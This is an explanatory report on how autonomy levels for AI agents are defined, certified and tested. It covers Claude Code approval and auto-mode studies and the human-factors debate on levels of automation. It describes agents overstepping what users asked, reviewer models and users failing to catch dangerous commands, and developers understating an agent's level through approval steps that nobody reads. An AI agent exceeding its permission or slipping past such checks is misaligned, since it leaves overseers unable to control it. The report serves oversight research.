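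An agent that needs an operator would go through five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the assessor expects and moving up or down from there. The level also depends heavily on the pass mark. The agent in the example would be at level 4 with a pass mark of 70% and at level 5 with one of 50%.

### Does the evaluation measure capability instead?

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a matter of design, so the result of an autonomy test should change when the design changes but not when only the agent's ability does. Three variations on the invented example show how assisted evaluation performs by this standard.

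| Agent | No help | With approvals | With advice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 72% | 86% | 3 |
| Same design, better model | 84% | Not needed | Not needed | 5 |
| Better model, and deployment blocked until the user approves | 0% | 84% | Not needed | 4 |
| Original model, with no way for the user to contribute | 58% | 58% | 58% | None |

The better model moves the agent from level 3 to level 5, although nobody has changed when it asks or what the user controls. To that extent, the evaluation measures capability. The third agent shows that the evaluation can also detect design. This agent must wait for approval, and the company counts a repair only once it is in service, so the agent repairs nothing when nobody is there to approve its work. Its level falls to 4 even though the model is as good as before.

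The last agent's user can only watch, so the agent is at level 5 by definition. But because the user can't help it, it never passes and never gets a level. The procedure therefore misses agents that are both fully autonomous and bad at their jobs, which are the kind a regulator would most want to find.

The trouble arises because Feng and colleagues want to measure the involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure looks for the least involvement it *needs*. An overconfident agent needs more help than it requests. If the programmer may volunteer advice, which is unclear from the outline, an agent that never asks for any could pass in the third round and be labelled level 3. A buyer would then expect it to consult people, but in ordinary use it would put its bad repairs into service along with the good ones.

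An assessor could distinguish the two by running the agent at its normal settings with a user available, logging every request it makes, and reporting the success rate separately. The original procedure would still be useful because it indicates how much freedom a company could reasonably give an agent, rather than how much the agent already has.

### Autonomy certificates

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page compares agents' autonomy ratings with openness about safety. Of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Feng and colleagues propose using autonomy levels in certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

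An independent body would issue the certificates. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

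The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's technical set-up or environment changed, with a faster procedure for small updates. That could be a heavy burden for products whose developers replace the underlying model several times a year. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them avoid bad combinations, such as a team of only level 1 agents, which would all wait for an operator's instructions.

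The weakness of assisted evaluation is more serious when a certificate promises that an agent will operate "no higher" than its stated level. An agent that needs a lot of help to pass would get a low level, but a low level on a certificate is supposed to mean that the agent leaves much of the control to its user. Pass rates alone can't show this, so certificates would need evidence about design, including code, settings and logs of what the agent asks for.

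The 2025 paper only proposed the certificates, and neither the Index nor the TrustX framework of July 2026 describes a certification scheme in operation. The Index records compliance with general assurance standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but these do not certify a level of autonomy.

### One click from level 5

Feng and colleagues warn against overstating the difference between levels 4 and 5. Several AI companies' safety policies treat an AI's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue, as a sign of greater risk. In a test of this ability, a level 5 agent might earn money alone while a level 4 agent stops for approval. The level 4 agent would appear safer, but the two pose similar risks if it needs only one click from a user to continue.

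An approval step is a real safeguard if the user reads each request and refuses the bad ones, but it only adds a delay if the user approves everything. The agent's level is the same in both cases because it describes the user's opportunity to refuse, not how they use it.

### From levels to risk tiers

A company can use the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* to sort its own agents by risk. The person filling it in selects one of the five user roles. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. They also score the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data is, whether its actions are reversible and how many people a failure could harm.

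These answers put the agent in one of three tiers. Tier 1 calls for basic measures such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require outside validation, reports to regulators and approval by the company's board. A score of 3 on any dimension, or autonomy level 5 alone, puts an agent in tier 3. The rule is strict so that low scores elsewhere cannot hide a serious danger.

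The framework's worked examples show how much the autonomy level adds.

| Example | Autonomy level | Highest score on any dimension | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion in an editor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision support | 1 to 2 | 3, for sensitive data | 3 |
| Purchasing and payments | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent that calls outside services | 3 | 3, for its reach and for ways data can leave | 3 |
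| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 5 | 3, on four dimensions | 3 |
| Self-directed business agent | 5 | 3, on four dimensions | 3 |

In all seven examples, the tier equals the highest score, so removing the autonomy level would not change any of the tiers. One reason is that the twelve dimensions already include autonomy, with a score of 3 for operation without real-time oversight. Anyone who selects level 5 will probably give that score as well. The framework also calculates an average score, but this has no effect either. The average can reach the tier 2 threshold of 1.5 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and a single score of 2 is already enough for tier 2.

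The decision-support example is the best argument for this design. A system that only advises doctors is at level 1 or 2, but it may handle regulated medical data, so it belongs in tier 3. A classification based on autonomy alone would have given it the lightest controls.

The tiers are too coarse for the coding agent that repairs billing software. Under the framework, any coding assistant connected to live systems should fall in tier 3. The agent would be there whether it asked for approval before every deployment or never asked, so keeping the approval step would not lower its tier. But for an agent whose other scores are all 2 or below, moving from level 4 to level 5 raises the tier and might bring in the board. The team that built the agent may be the one selecting its level, and it would have a reason to choose 4. It could perhaps justify that choice with an approval step in which people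 click the button without reading the request.

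## How users of a coding agent approve and interrupt it

A company that runs an agent can measure how people respond to its approval requests, as Anthropic has done for Claude Code. Staufer and colleagues placed this coding agent anywhere from level 1 to level 4 of the user-role scheme, depending on its settings. Usage records show which settings people choose and how often they intervene afterwards, so the company can use them to check whether an agent operates at a single level in practice.

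### Auto-approval and interruptions both increase

The main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, they saw only individual tool calls, such as one command or one web search. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records themselves, so they had Claude, the model behind Claude Code, judge how complex each task was and whether a person was involved.

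"Autonomy" here loosely means how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

| Measure | Comparison group | Result | Contrasting group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approve | Users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% | Users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
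| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | Users with about 10 sessions | 5% | More experienced users | About 9% |
| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | Simplest tasks | 87% | Highly complex tasks | 67% |

An ordered scale of autonomy assumes that the user does less as the agent gets more freedom. Experienced users' use of auto-approve suggests that they are moving up the scale, away from the approver's role at level 4, but their interruptions suggest a move down it. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplies missing technical context or a correction, as a consultant does at level 3. In another 7%, the user wants to take the next step personally, as a collaborator might at level 2.

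But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more involvement. Programmers who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command that they could otherwise have refused. Someone who used to answer forty requests in an afternoon and now interrupts one turn in eleven is doing much less than before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The trends in auto-approval and interruption are also separate averages, so they don't establish that the same users do both.

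A scale that counted every contact between user and agent would probably still rank experienced users' agents as more autonomous. But it would not show that these users have shifted from giving permission to giving corrections, a change that the user-role scheme classifies as a move down a level.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. It stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%). Other reasons were to clarify a vague request (13%), to get passwords or other access (12%) and to ask for approval (11%). A programmer may therefore be a consultant when picking an approach and, within the same hour, an approver when only signing off an action. The researchers caution that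 Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The customers' agents seem to show the opposite pattern, with less human involvement in complex work. Both patterns can hold, because a complex job may contain hundreds of tool calls, and a person who answers a few questions is not involved in most of them. The figures of 87% and 67% are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The researchers found that it was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved.

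### Harder tasks, default settings and other explanations

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead. Its researchers also offer other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the user's habits. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the increase in auto-approval may just be people finding the setting they wanted from the start.

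Selection may also explain the results, because the heaviest users may already have differed from other newcomers on their first day. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. The results may also not extend beyond programming, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it. A lawyer, for example, may need as much expertise to check a contract as to write it.

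Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions can therefore fall as an agent improves, even though experienced users interrupt more often than less experienced ones.

The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so model quality alone does not explain it. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users had doubled.

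The researchers conclude that the autonomy seen in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Claude decides when to ask, users decide how closely to watch, and the product sets the defaults. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, while Anthropic measured its use, so the two accounts are compatible. But Anthropic's finding limits what a certificate issued before release could guarantee, because the developer can choose the range of levels, but the users and the model determine where in that range a session falls.

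### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

The February study counted approvals but did not show whether people had read what they approved. Anthropic tested this in an experiment reported in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

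Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% did so early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
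| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, requiring approval from both the human and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

The result means that an approver's formal power to refuse can have little effect on what the agent does. Asking for approval more often might even make the problem worse if the number of requests causes the decline during long sessions. The article's figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since tiredness would produce the same decline.

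The testers may have been less careful than programmers at work, because they had no code or customers of their own to protect and could reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The article does not list the commands or report how often testers refused harmless ones, so readers cannot tell attentive refusals from random ones.

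Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article also promotes longer unattended runs, reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and compares Anthropic's models favourably with a competitor's. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want a replication, though none of this makes the count of 143 wrong. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about attacks through hidden instructions.

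Usage data suggest that people exercise control when the question is broader. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a change. Even so, commenting on a plan is closer to the consultant's role, so a user at level 3 may influence the work more than a user at level 4 who answers every request. This would match the order of the user-role scheme, which gives the consultant the larger role.

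### Independent evidence on approvals

Refusal rates can be high, and they can vary widely between actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

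Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain the higher rate. Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unwanted actions were common, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and participants had just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take. Under these conditions, it is much easier to notice a bad action than when a single bad command follows dozens of good ones.

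Plain descriptions of what a command will do may matter a great deal for coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the approval request gave the user too little information. Requests show the command but not its effect on the files. A programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever the script contains, and can't tell what that is from even a careful reading of the request. Some users who seem inattentive when they approve a request may therefore be poorly informed.

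Feng and colleagues' approver role includes letting users set the conditions for approval in advance. Yan tested this with another group, whose 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Their rate of blocking unwanted actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Participants in all the groups reported a strong sense of control, which suggests that asking users whether they feel in charge is a poor way to assign an autonomy level.

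Surveys of programmers are less direct evidence, because they record what people believe they do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that answering a request every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. But 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, so stepping in is common outside Anthropic's records too.

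In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the ratings and differences between activities for only 2%, so the kind of task alone predicts very little about how much autonomy an agent gets. The remaining 70% includes measurement error, but also variation in how much autonomy the same developer gives an agent from one activity to another. The developers used different agents, which may explain part of the difference between them.

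The survey also weakens the most reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's February figures, that experienced users replace approvals with better supervision. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy looked harder at the requests they still got, as one might expect if that interpretation were right. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested, these developers more often approved actions without close review. Careful review of finished code also had no clear link to careful review of requests. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

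Wu and colleagues had planned to ask about autonomy using the five user roles, but their three pilot participants found the options hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale. Three people is a small sample, but companies that classify their own agents by user role ask employees to make the same kind of judgment.

### When the approver is another model

In auto mode, a second model checks actions that the product's rules don't allow and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

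According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and a later release extended this to every plan. A new user who kept the default settings was an approver in July but usually not in September, even with the same model and task. The February figures on auto-approval predate this change.

The user-role scheme has no obvious place for the new arrangement. The reviewing model is not a user as Feng and colleagues define one, because it does not issue the initial request. The programmer is still the user but approves nothing most of the time. If no action is blocked, the programmer's role falls between approver and observer, where the scheme has no level. After three actions in a row are blocked, the programmer becomes an approver mid-session.

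The definitions of Feng and colleagues allow an agent to contain several models, so the reviewer can be counted as part of the agent. Under this simpler classification, the agent involves its user only when its internal check stops it, which is roughly level 4. But that might happen once a week, so the level would no longer indicate how much of the agent's work a person sees.

A third option is to define the approver by function and count the reviewing model as one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the model as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". The agent would keep its level even though a person no longer made the decision. A company that allows only approver-level agents to deploy its billing software probably meant that a programmer would look at each deployment, and under this option it would have to state that in its policy.

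Whether auto mode's reviewer can safely replace a human depends on how carefully that human reviewed actions. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed a far larger share when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

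In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite its history. What to allow is the user's decision, and a model can only infer it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

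## Experiments on levels of automation and human performance

If levels of automation predicted how well people work with a machine, a company could use them to choose a level for its coding agent. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested such predictions since the 1990s, mostly with simulated control tasks. They usually measure performance while the automation works, performance after it fails, workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening and expectation of what comes next.

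### Ten levels built from four functions

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) defines a ten-level scale by who performs each of four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. A person, a computer or both can perform each function, which allows 81 combinations. The scale uses ten of them.

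| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2, Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3, Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4, Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5, Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6, Blended decision-making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
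| 7, Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8, Automated decision-making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9, Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10, Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At level 5, a coding agent might list two possible repairs, let the programmer choose one or suggest another, and then make the chosen repair. The scale doesn't cover whether the system reports its actions to the human, which is what separates levels 7 to 9 of the 1978 scale, but it specifies who does what at every level.

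Thirty people worked through simulated trials at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, automating implementation improved performance the most. After a failure, however, people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating the selection of options improved performance only slightly, but people had a lower workload and better situation awareness. They may have had more time to watch the process because they had less to decide. This result does not fit the common belief that people lose track of a process whenever a machine takes over more of the decisions.

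Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. This runs counter to the reasoning behind intermediate levels, which designers had turned to as a compromise that would keep people involved without giving up the machine's help. On the scale, the person and the computer share the work of generating options at levels 4 to 6 and again at level 8, while the computer does it alone at level 7. A company that raised the level one step at a time would therefore run into the problem twice, and couldn't tell from the level number alone when to expect it.

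This may be because comparing the computer's options with one's own takes time, which is scarce in a fast-moving control task. A programmer planning a repair with an agent over an afternoon is under less pressure, so the result may not apply to the collaborator role in the user-role scheme. It still shows that the level number can matter less than which function the human and computer share.

### What 18 experiments show together

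Individual experiments often disagreed, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by "degree of automation", which merges the levels and stages of the four-stage model. One system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, automates a later stage, or both. They scored manual work as 0, the least automated system as 1, the next as 2, and so on.

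This rule cannot rank heavy automation at an early stage against light automation at a late one. For example, it cannot determine whether an alert that predicts aircraft collisions is more automated than an undersea arm that carries out its operator's plan. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that differed in this way.

The researchers also ranked the results, giving two systems different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. For example, if an experiment compares three systems with degrees 1, 2 and 3, and performance improves significantly at each step, tau is 1. If only the most automated system performs significantly better than the other two, the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and tau is about 0.82.

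The table gives the average tau across experiments. The *p*-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the direction the researchers expected, if the degree of automation made no difference.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
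| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | Not tested |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and a somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and manual performance after the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

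Only the first result is strong. The tests looked only for effects in the expected direction, which is defensible because the researchers had reasons to expect that direction. Tests that also allowed for the opposite effect would double the *p*-values, putting all but the first above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence on awareness is especially mixed. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found an improvement.

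The meta-analysis also recorded a steep rise in workload with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment (+0.80), although Endsley and Kaber had reported lower workload when the computer selected the option. The computer selects alone only at levels 8 to 10 of their scale, so workload should have fallen towards the top. The meta-analysis apparently lost or even reversed this finding by compressing ten levels and four functions into a single ranking.

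The most specific claim in the meta-analysis is that automation becomes risky when it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. Six experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary. The average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown. The researchers therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual work after a breakdown, so there is very little evidence for the −0.90 average.

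The meta-analysis gave no general support to middle levels either. Each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a drawback, and the researchers found no degree of automation below which the drawback disappeared. Their rankings also do not indicate how large the next drawback will be. A company could use them to predict that its programmers will probably recover less well if it moves a coding agent up a level, but not whether recovery will take an extra minute or an extra day.

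### The search for the trade-off in nuclear control rooms

In a 2018 position paper, Kaber acknowledged the inconsistent results but called for more detailed models of levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that more detail would not fix a concept that had predicted so little. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used participants other than students. Of the 12 values of tau from those four experiments, ten were zero, one was +1 (better routine performance with more automation), and one was −0.82 (worse performance).

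This is a serious objection to applying the average results to cockpits or power stations. But the trade-off may still exist there, because a tau of zero means only that the experiment found no significant difference. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three at each level, which is too few to detect anything but very large effects.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four older studies from nuclear control room simulators. In the first, from 1998, specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how much the operators had done by hand. They could get almost any classification, depending on how they combined these figures. Someone assessing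 a coding agent could face the same difficulty when choosing whether to count the agent's unsupervised actions, the minutes it works alone or the programmer's corrections.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Analysts searched for moments when the operators had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After specialists examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

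The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Most of its participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) appears to be the full publication of the second procedure study. Licensed crews tested a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and a valve failed to close. Awareness increased with automation, and neither workload nor performance after the failure changed significantly. These results differ from the lumberjack effect, which implies that crews with more support should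 have had a lower workload but poorer awareness and more trouble with the valve.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The first was that the plant's valve had failed while the computer support kept working. They argued that a test of the lumberjack effect needs the support itself to fail, for instance by giving a wrong instruction or suddenly shutting down. Similarly, a reliable coding agent may well help a programmer deal with a crashed billing server, but that does not show how the programmer would cope if the agent misdiagnosed the crash.

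This objection limits what readers can conclude from the experiment about the lumberjack effect, but the experiment is still informative about control rooms. Crews are there partly to deal with stuck valves, and a designer would want to know whether automated procedures make crews worse at it.

The objection about awareness is stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning used a questionnaire in which operators judged how important various plant measurements were. As Wickens and colleagues point out, someone may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also answered after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. However, the questionnaire's scores had varied between scenarios, and it had worked well in another control-room experiment. This suggests that it measures something real, but not necessarily whether operators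 knew the plant's state at the moment of failure.

A third objection is that the experiment had only eight crews, so even a fairly large loss of performance might not have reached statistical significance. The increase in awareness was narrowly significant, however, so the small sample alone cannot explain why that result contradicted the prediction.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, as the 2020 article acknowledged, so it could test whether automation harms recovery but not whether that harm comes with better routine performance. In their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed what seems to be the same experiment with a tau of zero for routine performance and no value for performance after a failure. They seem to have changed their minds about whether handling a stuck valve is routine work, which shows how much the test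 depends on the definition of failure.

The last objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. With more automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying involved, as expected from the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because measured performance had not changed. Ratings can mislead, as in Yan's permission experiment, where people felt in control while approving unwanted actions. But the control-room operators were experienced, and they reported a problem, while Yan's participants did not. The operators' ratings are weak evidence of worse performance but a good reason to look for it in a larger experiment.

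In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five objections and kept their conclusion that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues had already conceded much of this by describing the effect's application to real work settings as an open question. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what designers should assume until that question is settled. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a good reason not to treat the 2014 averages as design data for a power station, but they don't justify assuming that its operators could safely take over from a highly automated system that fails.

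Other research on complex work supports one part of the predicted pattern. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation* (2015), found that perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, both in normal running and during disruption. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. also thought a middle level could bring much of the benefit, perhaps at a lower cost. Disruption to the work differs from failure of the automation, so these results do not test the most disputed prediction.

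### Do designers need levels anyway?

Endsley also contributed *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* to the 2018 debate. Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, present the level of autonomy as one of several choices in designing automation, along with what to automate and when. The levels run from manual work, through help with implementing or deciding, to supervisory control and full automation.

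A defence of levels on these grounds does not depend on the lumberjack effect. Even if no experiment can predict how well programmers will supervise a coding agent, whoever builds it must decide whether it may deploy its own fixes, whether or not they use the word "level".

But the decision need not take the form of a level. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that began with policies based on a simple hierarchy of automation levels. The airlines found that pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that do not form a hierarchy. They then let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level. They still had to decide what the automation would do, so their experience supports Endsley's view that a choice is necessary but counts against ranking the choices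 in a single order.

Endsley and Kaber's four functions may therefore be more useful to a designer than their ten levels. A company can record that its agent generates the options, a programmer selects one and the agent implements it. Calling this arrangement "level 7" adds little, and may lead readers to think it is riskier than level 6, even though the 1999 evidence points to a problem with shared options at level 6.

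### Few controlled comparisons for AI agents

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that had people work with the same language-model agent at several levels and measured both their routine performance and their recovery after the agent failed. The 2026 permission experiments were narrower. Yan compared different ways of giving permission, and Anthropic's testers all had the same role and received one dangerous request each. Neither experiment shows whether a consultant understands an agent's work better than an approver does, or which of them could finish the job if the agent stopped.

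The older experiments can only partly fill this gap. In the 2014 meta-analysis, performance after a failure meant how well people did a task by hand once the automation had broken down completely. A programmer will almost certainly notice if a coding agent stops working, but a repair that passes the test and miscalculates customers' bills is harder to notice and more dangerous. The meta-analysis counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, so the evidence most relevant to bad repairs is in its results on awareness, which are among its weaker ones.

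Researchers could test the five user roles directly by giving groups of programmers the same agent and the same faults, assigning each group one role, and planting a few plausible but wrong repairs. They could count how many wrong repairs each group noticed, then take the agent away and time how long the programmers needed to finish by hand. The collaborator role would need at least three groups: one in which the agent proposes the repairs, one in which the programmer does, and one in which both do. Otherwise the experiment could miss the difference that Endsley and Kaber found.

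The agent's reliability would have to vary as well. Endsley argues that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. If that holds for coding agents, programmers in the same role would miss a larger share of bad repairs when the agent makes them in one job in a hundred than when it makes them in one job in ten. A company could then weaken its supervision by installing a more reliable model, even if the agent's level stayed the same.

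## The cognitive-engineering case against a single scale

The experiments on levels of automation tested whether a higher level makes people work better or worse. Cognitive engineering is the field that fits machines and jobs to the way people think. Its specialists make the more basic objection that one ordered scale cannot describe how a person and a machine divide their work, so better experiments on levels would not help much. Advisers to the US Department of Defense reached a similar view in 2012.

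### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy", on which the services were spending a lot of time and money. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force studied drones and other unmanned vehicles and was not hostile to them; it found that the armed forces underused proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. The report uses "autonomy" in a different sense, to mean a capability that lets a machine carry out some action automatically, or govern itself within programmed limits, so a drone can have many autonomous functions while a crew watches it throughout.

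The Board's main reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and people and machines can divide each one differently. On a surveillance flight, for example, a drone may follow its route on its own while one person points the camera and another interprets the pictures with the help of software. The division may change again for the landing. Because the drone operates at several levels at once, no single level describes it well.

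The Board also objected that planners had turned Sheridan's levels into a development roadmap, as if each level were a harder stage of engineering and the top one were the goal. It saw the levels as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. Because of the roadmap, programmers concentrated on what the vehicle could do by itself and neglected the displays and tools its crew needed. According to the Board, this led to brittle designs, which cope badly with unexpected conditions, and to extra staff to fill the gaps. The task force relied on briefings, site visits and a review of Pentagon-funded studies. These are good evidence that planners misread the levels, but weaker evidence that the misreading caused the staffing problems, which the Board also blamed on rushed deployment in wartime.

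Instead of using levels, the Board proposed that designers consider three things: what the machine does for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander; how the division of work changes during a mission; and what the whole system loses when one part improves. For example, software that finds the best plan for familiar conditions may leave the crew less able to handle a surprise. Bornstein (2015) repeated the recommendation in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a Pentagon briefing to industry.

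This framework is a set of questions rather than a measure, so a buyer could not use it to rank two products. The Board also rejected discrete levels more firmly than it rejected a single scale. It still described autonomy as a continuum from human control of every decision to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

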